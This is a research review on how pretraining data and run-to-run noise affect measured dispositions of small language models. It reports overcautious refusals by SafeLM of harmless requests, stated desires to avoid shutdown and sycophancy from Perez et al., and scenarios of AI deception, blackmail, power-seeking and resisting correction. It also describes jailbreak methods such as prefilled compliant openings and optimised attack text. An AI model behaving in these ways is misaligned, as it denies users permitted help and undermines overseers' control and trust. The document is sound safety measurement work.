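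Even three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a large model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Its average benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per setting, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

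The 3.44-point figure may not apply to other dispositions, because the amount of noise in the same three runs differed widely between behaviours. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, and the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. But the typical share of Greek in the models' reasoning stayed at 100%, and the length of that reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. These runs repeat a later stage of training rather than pretraining, however, and a score of 100% has no room to rise. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ were 1 point for some disposition, three runs per recipe would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points. If it were 7 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 30 runs per recipe.

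### Why more items don't solve the problem

A team that can't afford more runs might add items instead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows the limits of this approach on benchmarks where a language model, called the judge, rates the answers. The uncertainty in a system's score is

$$V = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{IJ} + \frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{IJT}$$

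where $I$, $J$ and $T$ are the numbers of items, judges and repeated ratings. The term $V_{\text{judge}}$ is large when judges favour different systems, and the formula divides it only by the number of judges. Based on 350,000 ratings, Anand estimated that going from 30 to 80 items on the MT-Bench benchmark would lower the minimum detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

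Training runs play the same role in a comparison of recipes. Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the conventional target. With unlimited items, the reliability of a recipe comparison is $QR/(QR+1)$, where $R$ is the number of training runs per recipe. The refusal test has a $Q$ of about 1.04, so one run per recipe gives a reliability of 0.51, and reaching 0.8 takes four runs.

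Disposition tests that use a classifier have both problems. Collecting more answers wouldn't have settled whether WildGuard or Qwen3Guard was right about the refusals.

Adding items can even make the conclusions worse if the error bars include only item noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated this with votes on chatbot answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts, but each simulated tester used one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the 95% intervals contained the target, fewer than with 100 comparisons, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt.

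The effect on a comparison of recipes could be much larger. For example, two equivalent recipes might each have one run, a rate of 40% and run-to-run noise of 3.44 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the item error of the difference between two scores on the same items is about the same as the item error of a single score. A team that allows only for this error will wrongly find a significant difference 16% of the time with 100 items, 55% with 1,000 and 76% with 4,000.

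Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of noise before spending the rest of the budget. On a safety benchmark of 141 items, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

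A pilot for comparing data recipes would similarly need a few runs of at least one recipe. Such runs are sometimes already public, as with DataDecide's three 1B runs per recipe.

### Resampling runs and items together

Once a team has several runs, it needs a way to include both runs and items in its error bars. Sellam and colleagues created the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For two recipes trained from scratch, it works like this:

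1. For each recipe, draw $R$ runs at random from its $R$ runs, putting each one back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $n$ items in the same way, and use this same set for both recipes.
3. Calculate the difference between the recipes' average scores on the items drawn.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences estimates the uncertainty from runs and items combined, and the share that fall on the wrong side of zero is a one-sided p-value.

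If the team changes existing models, it should draw each original model together with its changed version to keep the benefit of comparing a model with itself. If the items come in groups, it should draw whole groups. Winogender's 720 sentences are grouped by occupation, so Sellam and colleagues drew occupations when they tested the bias score.

If the differences follow a bell curve, the three p-values from the comparison of models trained on gender-swapped text correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 for runs alone, 0.041 for occupations alone and 0.057 for both. Adding the first two variances gives a standard error of 0.050. The remaining variance may come from particular occupations having effects that vary between runs, which is part of the residual in the combined formula.

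The Multi-Bootstrap underestimates run-to-run noise when there are few runs. With one run per recipe, every draw picks the same run, so the estimated noise is zero. With three, the run part of the variance is on average a third too small, which makes that part of the standard error 18% too small. Sellam and colleagues had 25 runs, so this hardly affected them. They prove that the method works as the numbers of runs and items both become large, so the proof doesn't cover three runs. With so few runs, a $t$-test on the run averages is safer, although it treats the items as fixed.

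### More runs or larger models?

Each of Chang and colleagues' 1B runs of 100 billion tokens took 745 H200 chip-hours. At that rate, comparing two recipes takes about 1,500 chip-hours with one run each. Detecting a 10-point difference takes four runs each, or about 6,000 chip-hours, and detecting a 5-point difference takes nine runs each, or about 13,400. Nine runs of all 25 recipes would need about 168,000 chip-hours, twice what the FineWeb team used for all of its more than 70 ablation models.

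Testing a model with twenty answers to each of 3,212 prompts takes roughly 0.01% of the computation for pretraining it. The answers come to at most 33 million tokens, and generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one. Repeating the post-training is also worthwhile if it takes much less computation than another pretraining run. With three pretraining runs per recipe, post-training each one twice instead of once lowers the standard error of the recipe's average from 1.99 to about 1.8 points.

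A team could also spend the money on a larger model. H100 and H200 chips run this kind of calculation at about the same speed, so one of Tice and colleagues' 6.9B runs, at 20,000 H100 hours, costs as much as 27 runs at 1B. Chang and colleagues report a similar scale of cost for Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B runs, each of which took about 15,000 hours on the older A100 chip.

If run-to-run noise were the same at both sizes, one 6.9B run per recipe could detect a difference of 13.6 points. For the same money, 27 runs per recipe at 1B could detect a difference of 2.6 points. Averaging $c$ runs reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, so the larger models would give a clearer result only if the ratio of the true difference to the run-to-run noise were more than 5.2 times ($\sqrt{27}$) as large at 6.9B as at 1B.

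But detecting a difference at 1B is useful only if it also holds in the larger models that the team cares about. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the recipes' true effects at the two sizes. If the effects and the noise follow bell curves, the probability that $R$ small runs per recipe put a random pair in the order that holds at the larger size is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\rho\sqrt{\frac{QR}{QR+1}}\right)$$

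For comparison, one run of each recipe at the larger size gives the right answer 75% of the time if $Q$ is 1 at that size. The table also uses a $Q$ of 1 for the small models.

| Correlation between sizes ($\rho$) | 3 runs per recipe at 1B | 27 runs per recipe at 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 70% |

If the correlation is high, three small runs do about as well as one large run with a ninth of the compute. If it is below about 0.71, no number of small runs can match a single large one. Extra small runs also help less when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 3 runs to 27 adds only 3 percentage points.

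DCLM measured correlations between model sizes for capability, so $\rho$ for a disposition is uncertain. It may make sense to do three or four small training runs per recipe, then use some of the remaining budget to check a few clearly different recipes at a larger size.

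## Which disposition differences have been found in models of up to about 2B parameters?

Several groups have changed how toxic a small model's writing is, or how readily it refuses, by changing its pretraining. Most of them trained one model per dataset, so they couldn't measure run-to-run noise. As a rough guide, in the refusal test on DataDecide's 1B models, with one run per recipe, two compliance rates have to differ by about 9.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Other tests may be more or less noisy.

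### Toxic text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives that used a classifier's ratings of the text. The best overall was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its rating. The model learns from both kinds of sentence, and the experimenters later prompt it with the "good" marker.

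They drew 4,096 passages from each model and had the classifier estimate the probability that each was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of this gap is at most 0.0019. The gap is nearly seven times that, which is too large for sampling noise to explain.

The error bars cover variation across repeated fine-tuning and repeated attacks on the models, but not across pretraining runs. For the gap to be statistically insignificant, the standard deviation between pretraining runs would have to be at least 0.0047, a third of the ordinary model's score. Chance in the conditional run alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the other four methods also lowered toxicity, each in a separate run. But all five methods share one baseline, and if it were unusually toxic, they would all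 look more effective than they are.

The results for personal information, such as names and email addresses, are less certain. Conditional training from the start gave 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 when it covered only the second half of training. A standard deviation of 10% between runs would make that difference insignificant.

These models also aren't strictly ablation models. Of the five methods, only filtering out the worst documents changes just the data, and Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. The same classifier rated the training text and scored the output, so some of the improvement may be specific to what that classifier detects.

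In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different seeds on each mix. Because the C4 amount was fixed, the total training data grew with the 4chan share, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

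The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic service rated the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the models trained without 4chan text to those trained with 10%. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

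| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction training | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment, the 4chan models were more toxic by 8 and 15 points. With two runs per mix, the 8-point gap is significant if the standard deviation between runs is below about 4 points, and the 15-point gap if it is below about 7.6. As further evidence, toxicity kept rising as the 4chan share went from 0% to 20%. If the data made no difference, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of five mixes falling in that order. Testing a series of doses can partly make up for having few runs of each.

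After DPO the order reversed, and the models trained on 4chan text were less toxic by 11 and 17 points. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent toxicity distinctly before later training can suppress it. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text slightly better after training with 25% 4chan text, by about 0.9 points on average. Whatever the mechanism, a team that ranked these datasets by base-model toxicity would choose the wrong one for an assistant.

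Some of the smaller gaps are weak evidence. After instruction training alone, the 4chan models were only about 2 points less toxic, which could easily be chance. An automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against strongly steered models trained without 4chan data, and on 38.5% against those trained with it. That gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, even before allowing for noise between runs.

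The measured reduction in toxicity also depends on the choice of prompts. Two earlier methods, tested for comparison, add toxicity labels to the pretraining text and prompt the model for non-toxic output at test time. They roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but only lowered it from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Complying with harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report cutting the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4% in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 600 billion tokens. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5. They then used another language model to rewrite the milder harmful passages to explain the risks, and to turn the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and into moral lessons resembling educational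 web pages. They also inserted a warning tag at various points in harmful passages.

The two headline figures were measured after two further stages of training. After the first, safety post-training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues then trained the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken refusals.

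| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The result in the last row isn't purely an effect of pretraining data, since the tagged model's post-training also included tagged examples. The tags are meant for use with a text generation method that discards the half of the candidate continuations that seem most likely to lead to a tag.

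Each row has only one model. The other data changes combined lowered the rate by 18.8 points, about twice the yardstick, but several of the single steps are too small to trust. For example, moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, and keeping only harmless text raised it by 5.0. Mathematics training may also add noise. The base models differed more, with attack success of 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining.

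A related experiment makes the surprising filtering result more believable. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same kinds of rewritten text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The model trained only on harmless text was the least safe base model. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the rewritten text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

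The error bands cover five seeds, but those seeds appear to control the random sampling of answers, because the bands vanish when the model generates text without randomness. The evidence on timing therefore comes from one pretraining run per schedule. The best schedule also depended on when the models were tested, and after mathematics training it was the one starting at 0% or 20%.

Filtering could backfire because a model that has never seen harmful text can't recognise it. It may also fail because a model can infer what was removed from what remains, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Safe Data* with models of 135 million parameters. They wrote 2.5 billion tokens of text about an invented world of drugs and their effects, then removed every statement of which drug to use to cause a given harm. When they asked a model trained on the remaining text for such a drug and supplied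 the start of an answer, it gave the right one 30.6% of the time. It could work backwards from descriptions of side effects, which were still in the data.

Removing all mention of harmful outcomes from the training data brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that loss was unavoidable, because some of these questions were about harmful side effects, which the training data no longer covered.

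Their main experiment used 1.7B models and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational quality. After every 100 words or so, they inserted a short verdict on whether the preceding passage was safe. They added an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict to train the model to stop writing there. The base model trained this way completed 2.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model.

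They then added similar verdicts to the post-training examples of some models. The table gives the share of harmful answers under two attacks. In the first, the experimenters supplied the first 20 characters of a compliant answer to each of 330 harmful requests. In the second, a program searched for text that made the model comply when added to a request.

| Where the model saw safety verdicts | Supplied opening | Optimised text |
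|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

The verdict-trained base model lost its advantage after ordinary post-training. Under the second attack, it did much worse than the model that had seen no verdicts, though on another set of requests the two models had almost equal rates under the same attack (22.4% and 21.2%). Verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training also used them. Even then, the gain over using verdicts in post-training alone was 10.2 points under the first attack, barely more than the yardstick, and 5.9 points under the second.

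Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 135M, 360M and 4B parameters, and the models that saw verdicts at both stages were the most robust at every size. That consistency matters more than any single gap. But one of their tests at 360M suggests considerable noise. They put the verdicts 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words apart, and the optimised attack produced harmful answers to 4.4%, 29.8%, 24.2% and 6.4% of requests, respectively. If frequent verdicts protect a model, the model with the widest spacing should have done worst. They trained only one model per spacing, so chance in training or in the attack may account for much of this pattern.

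Absolute compliance rates aren't comparable between these studies. The ordinary 1.7B base model complied with 44% of harmful prompts in one and 9.9% in the other, although both teams used prompts from the same collection and trained largely on FineWeb-Edu text. The amount of training, the rest of the data and how answers were judged could all have contributed to the gap.

### A difference that appears only after more training

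In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model that had seen 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the total so far, from a different source. The sources were two web corpora (FineWeb-Edu and DCLM), mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, and safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then went through the same instruction training and DPO, with three seeds each.

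After instruction training, the copy with safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the FineWeb-Edu copy refused 89.5%. DPO, which rewarded general helpfulness, then lowered the average refusal rate on about 1,500 prompts from three test sets by 32.2 points for the FineWeb-Edu copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy. The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method can fail badly, but WildGuard gave a similar difference on the same answers.

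Their analysis of variance across the six copies gives an $F$ statistic of 3.3 before DPO and 16.4 after. With $R$ seeds per copy, $Q = (F-1)/R$, which is about 0.8 before DPO and 5.1 after. These values aren't directly comparable with the $Q$ of about 1 for DataDecide's recipes, because the seeds here affect only post-training and testing. All six copies share one pretraining history, so most of the noise from pretraining is absent. It would still be useful to know how far apart two copies would end up after training on different samples of the same web text.

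Several follow-up experiments suggest that the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one copy. A new copy trained on the safety text once, instead of 2.3 times, lost 24.4 points of refusal, close to the original safety copy's 23.6 in the same rerun. The FineWeb-Edu copy lost 32.8. In a different model, Pythia-1B, the losses were 10.5 points after safety text and 25.3 after web text. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic also left the safety copy with a smaller loss, 6.1 points instead of 16.9.

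This design is sensitive and needs little compute, since training a model of this size on 500 million tokens would take only a few hours on one H200 chip. But it tests only what happens when the text comes last. Of two copies trained on both the safety text and the DCLM text, the one that got the safety text second lost 20.9 points, while the one that got it first lost 35.9. Such an experiment therefore can't show what a corpus does when its documents are spread evenly through pretraining.

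### How much does the model have to understand?

These results mostly concern tendencies that a model can learn from patterns in text. A classifier can recognise an insult or a phone number in a single sentence, and a refusal usually begins with one of a few phrases. Small models plausibly learn these tendencies well before they can reason about what an AI system should do after discovering its own mistake.

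The models that Lu and colleagues tested fit this picture. They scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, yet differed clearly in how much refusal they lost. A lettered test of honesty would probably have measured very little in the same models. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were. This suggests a stronger general habit of refusing, with little improvement in judging harm. (In the Pythia models, though, refusals of harmless requests hardly differed.)

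SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, can refuse harmless requests for crude reasons. When Li, Tang and colleagues asked it for a nappy advertisement, it declined because the product was for children. It also declined to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling this culturally inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in needless refusals on their own 300 harmless prompts.

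But refusal involves more than copying phrases. The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, yet it didn't consistently protect refusals. Synthetic educational text, which had nothing to do with safety, protected them on two of the three test sets. Even the 135M models in the invented world of drugs did more than repeat what they had read, since they reversed facts that the text gave in only one direction. That world was small and its sentences followed templates, so reversing its facts was much easier than understanding an unfamiliar story about an AI system.

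The useful distinction between tests is probably how much they require the model to understand, and refusal tests fall somewhere in the middle. The main results of these studies don't include choices between honest and deceptive actions, so they can't show that small models lack dispositions toward honesty or deception. A direct test would give the same pairs of small models a toxicity test, a refusal test and a set of scenarios with comprehension questions. If a data change affected the toxicity and refusal scores but not the scenario scores, the answers to the comprehension questions would indicate whether the models had no preference or hadn't understood the scenarios.

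### Deliberate changes and ordinary filtering

Nearly all the large effects come from deliberate interventions, in which researchers chose a disposition and then inserted, rewrote or labelled text that bears directly on it. Any effect of an ordinary data recipe on disposition is a by-product, and a method that easily detects the effects of deliberate interventions could still miss it.

One reason is the amount of relevant text. Adding 10% of 4chan text raised toxicity by 8 points on one test and 15 on another. If the effect is proportional, a recipe with one percentage point more of such text would raise toxicity by about 0.8 and 1.5 points. With a standard deviation between runs of 2 points, detecting those differences with 80% power would take about 98 runs per recipe on the first test and 28 on the second. The effect may not be proportional, since the first few toxic documents may matter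 more than later ones, but the intervention provides little evidence about differences this small.

Lu and colleagues varied the amount of earlier training and the amount of safety and web text added after it. The same 500 million tokens of added text produced a difference of 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points (standard deviation 4.5) after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. After 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 50 million tokens of added text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

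Researchers also tend to test interventions in ways that closely match the training. The same classifier supplied the "good" and "bad" markers and scored the output, and models trained on safety verdicts could use the same format to stop their own output. Comparisons of ordinary corpora have no such matched test, and the testers may not know which disposition to look for.

The few comparisons between ordinary recipes in these experiments found small or uncertain effects. DCLM text protected against DPO no better than FineWeb-Edu text, but this was a weak test because the training data differed only in the last 1% of training. Keeping only harmless web text raised attack success by 5 points, when a developer would expect it to fall, but this result comes from a single pair of runs. The refusal test by Chang and colleagues is still the best evidence that ordinary recipes matter, although much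 of its signal comes from one recipe with an extreme filter.

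## Which dispositions show up only in larger models?

Choices about honesty and deception probably require more understanding than insults or refusals do, so small models may show no tendency either way, even when their data encourages one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran one pretraining experiment at two model sizes and found a clear effect on moral dilemmas only at the larger size.

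Minder and colleagues wanted a model to acquire an assistant's values while it was still learning from web text. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and individual rights. Another language model read the first part of a document and, guided by the constitution, wrote a short first-person reflection on it. The researchers inserted one reflection, averaging about 53 tokens, into each of about 10% of the documents. They chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text.

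At each size they trained five variants:

- an untreated model, which saw ordinary text
- a filtered model, which learned nothing from the harmful documents
- an early model, which saw the reflections throughout pretraining
- a late model, which saw the same reflections only in the final stage
- a combined model, which saw them throughout and again at the end

All five then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which a language model had rewritten the assistant's answers to express the constitution's values.

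The first test had 678 questions, each with a scenario and four possible actions. Only one action followed the constitution, which the model couldn't see. The second test was further from the training data. It used AIRiskDilemmas, an existing set of two-option dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The score is how often the model chooses an action with a risk label, such as deception, so a gain on this test means a lower score.

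| Result after post-training | 1.7B model, 100 billion tokens | 3B model, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution score, untreated model | 26% | 55.2% |
| Constitution score, early model | 37% | 66.7% |
| Early model's gain on the hardest third of the questions | about 6 points | about 18 points |
| Early model's gain on the dilemmas | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |

On the constitution questions, the untreated 1.7B model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The early model still led by about 11 points at both sizes. On the dilemmas, the five small models made risky choices between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. Some dilemmas have two risky options, so a model choosing at random would also score above 50%, and these rates don't show that the models preferred risk.

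The models' priorities also changed only at the larger size. Minder and colleagues ranked 16 values by the choices each model made in the dilemmas, where each action is labelled with the values it favours. At 3B, the early and combined models put truthfulness and justice first, while the other three put learning and creativity first. At 1.7B, all five variants ranked truthfulness 13th.

Resistance to jailbreaks appeared at both sizes, with the variants in a similar order. But the differences at 1.7B were small, with average attack success rates between 13.9% and 19.4% across the five variants. When post-training used the original answers instead of the rewritten ones, the rates rose to between 35.1% and 43.7%. The choice of post-training data affected jailbreak resistance much more than the reflections did.

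### Size, data or chance?

The 3B models trained on five times as much text as the 1.7B models, so either the extra data or the extra parameters could explain the result. The two changes together required nearly nine times as much computation. The architecture and the set of documents with reflections also differed. Training the 1.7B models on 500 billion tokens would help separate these explanations, but it would take about 4,000 GPU-hours per model, compared with 790 for the original 1.7B run and 6,300 for the 3B run. Both sizes are above 1 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens in smaller ablation models.

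Minder and colleagues apparently trained each variant once, and their error bars leave out variation between training seeds. Some of the five variants also share most of their training. The late model starts from a checkpoint of the untreated model, taken before the last 10% of training, and the combined model starts from the same point in the early model's run. The early and combined models both put truthfulness first, but their agreement is weak confirmation, because if the early run happened to turn out well, the combined model would probably benefit too.

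The 18.2-point gain on the dilemmas at 3B is probably real. With one run of each, it is significant if the standard deviation between runs is below about 6.6 points. That standard deviation is unknown for these dilemmas, but it was 3.44 points for compliance with jailbreaks in DataDecide's 1B models.

Whether the gain grows with scale is less certain, because that comparison combines the noise of four runs. The increase from 2.2 to 18.2 points is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 4.1 points at both sizes. For the increase on the hardest constitution questions, the limit is about 3.1 points, which is less than the noise in the jailbreak test. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect at 1.7B. If the dilemmas were as noisy as the jailbreak test, the 95% interval around the 2.2-point gain would run from about −7 to 12 points.

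### Documents about AI at 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues found an even larger effect on similar choices. They had 4,174 scenarios. For each of 2,671 of these, they had language models write thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, in which an AI faced a similar situation. The AI took the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in another. They added each set to the training data of a separate model, where it made up about 1% of the text. They used the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect would generalise.

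The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training. The last two columns give the largest standard deviation between runs at which the gap from the ordinary model would still be significant, assuming one run of each model.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios | Noise limit, matching | Noise limit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
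| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 5.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.8 | 12.2 |

The effect of the aligned documents is too large for noise to plausibly explain. It also appeared in a second pair of runs, so one unusual baseline can't explain it either. In that pair, Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents to text with most discussion of AI removed, and misaligned choices fell from 30.9% to 4.2% on the matching scenarios and from 21.7% to 4.0% on the held-out ones.

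Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points. Those gaps would exceed noise like the jailbreak test's, but not noise twice as large. After post-training, the model with aligned documents scored 74% on ARC Easy, while the ordinary model scored 85% and the model with the same documents added to the filtered text scored 84%. If runs can differ by 10 points on simple science questions for no obvious reason, they could differ by a similar amount on the scenarios, so the gaps call for some caution.

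The 6-point rise from the misaligned documents is too small to trust by itself. Models that saw these documents only late in training provide better evidence, because they shared the ordinary model's pretraining run and most of the pretraining noise cancels out. Adding the documents during midtraining raised the rate of misaligned choices on the matching scenarios to 67.2%, and adding them in a short stage after midtraining raised it to 73.5%. So the documents can make a model choose misaligned actions more often, but it isn't clear how large the effect is when they are spread throughout pretraining.

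After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 33.5% of the time. The models that saw misaligned documents late in pretraining did so about 42% of the time, but the model that saw them throughout did so only 20.9% of the time. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to suppress later, as seemed to happen with text from 4chan. But the low figure comes from one pretraining run, which may have turned out unusually well by chance, and a second run could test this.

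Tice and colleagues trained only 6.9B models. Their results show that data can strongly affect choices about deception and power-seeking at that size, but they don't show that the effect is absent at 1B or 300M.

### Effects that may fade in larger models

Tests on a small model could also overestimate how much training data would affect a larger one. If thousands of documents describe an AI facing a dilemma and doing the right thing, a small model might learn to associate the word "AI" with responsible-sounding answers. A larger model has learned much more about AI from other text, and its developers usually give it far more post-training, so the same documents might change it less.

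OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

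The three models ranked in the expected order on the original scenarios, but the gaps were smaller than at 6.9B, and smaller still on the held-out scenarios. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned model did better in a blackmail scenario, while the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. In tests where the three models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

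We would expect these results if such documents worked mainly on small models, but they don't establish that this is the case. OpenAI used fewer documents and added a long stage of reasoning training, and either could have weakened the effect. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models did, which left less room for improvement.

How closely the documents match the test may matter as much as model size. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction in their 6.9B models, one of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion and one of stories about a virtuous character with a newly invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents based on the test scenarios. Those documents made little difference to ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, so even at 6.9B a dramatic result can reflect a fairly narrow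 change.

### Do sycophancy and self-preservation grow with size?

Early work suggested that some undesirable tendencies become stronger as models grow. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer and expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Training on human feedback increased models' stated desire to avoid being shut down.

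The sycophancy result may reflect larger models' better ability to work out what a user would like to hear, rather than a greater eagerness to please. If a prompt describes the user's background and then asks a two-option political question, a model that can't infer the user's view from that background will agree with the user about half the time. As models get better at this inference, agreement will rise above 50% even if their tendency to flatter stays the same. A fair comparison between sizes would also ask each model which answer the user probably prefers.

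In more recent results, larger models are not always worse. Tice and colleagues' scenarios include both behaviours, and OpenAI's model chose the aligned action in them more often than the 6.9B models did, even after training on documents about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues also tested three existing assistants of about 7 billion parameters, giving them only instructions on how to answer. Llama-2 chose the misaligned action in 44.1% of the matching scenarios, OLMo-2 in 17.3% and OLMo-3 in 15.2%. These models are almost the same size, so differences in training must account for nearly all of the gap.

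These figures combine many behaviours, so they don't show how any one of them, such as sycophancy or self-preservation, changes with size. The same training can also affect behaviours differently. In Minder and colleagues' 3B models, early reflections reduced risky choices most for deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a measured target. But the untreated model made the fewest risky choices when the risk was resisting human correction. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, with several runs of each, and report each behaviour separately.

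### When some runs learn and others don't

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is missing in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. They usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes looks like an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models of each size and found that chance often determined which ones had the ability.

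In one experiment, researchers replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with random values. They then continued training the models on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. This takes much less compute than 80 complete pretraining runs but only approximates them.

When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the 0.5B models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four letters. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 0.5B models failed, and with more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above the level of guessing. The 1.5B models did so consistently at 10%. More relevant data, like more parameters, raised the chance that a run would succeed.

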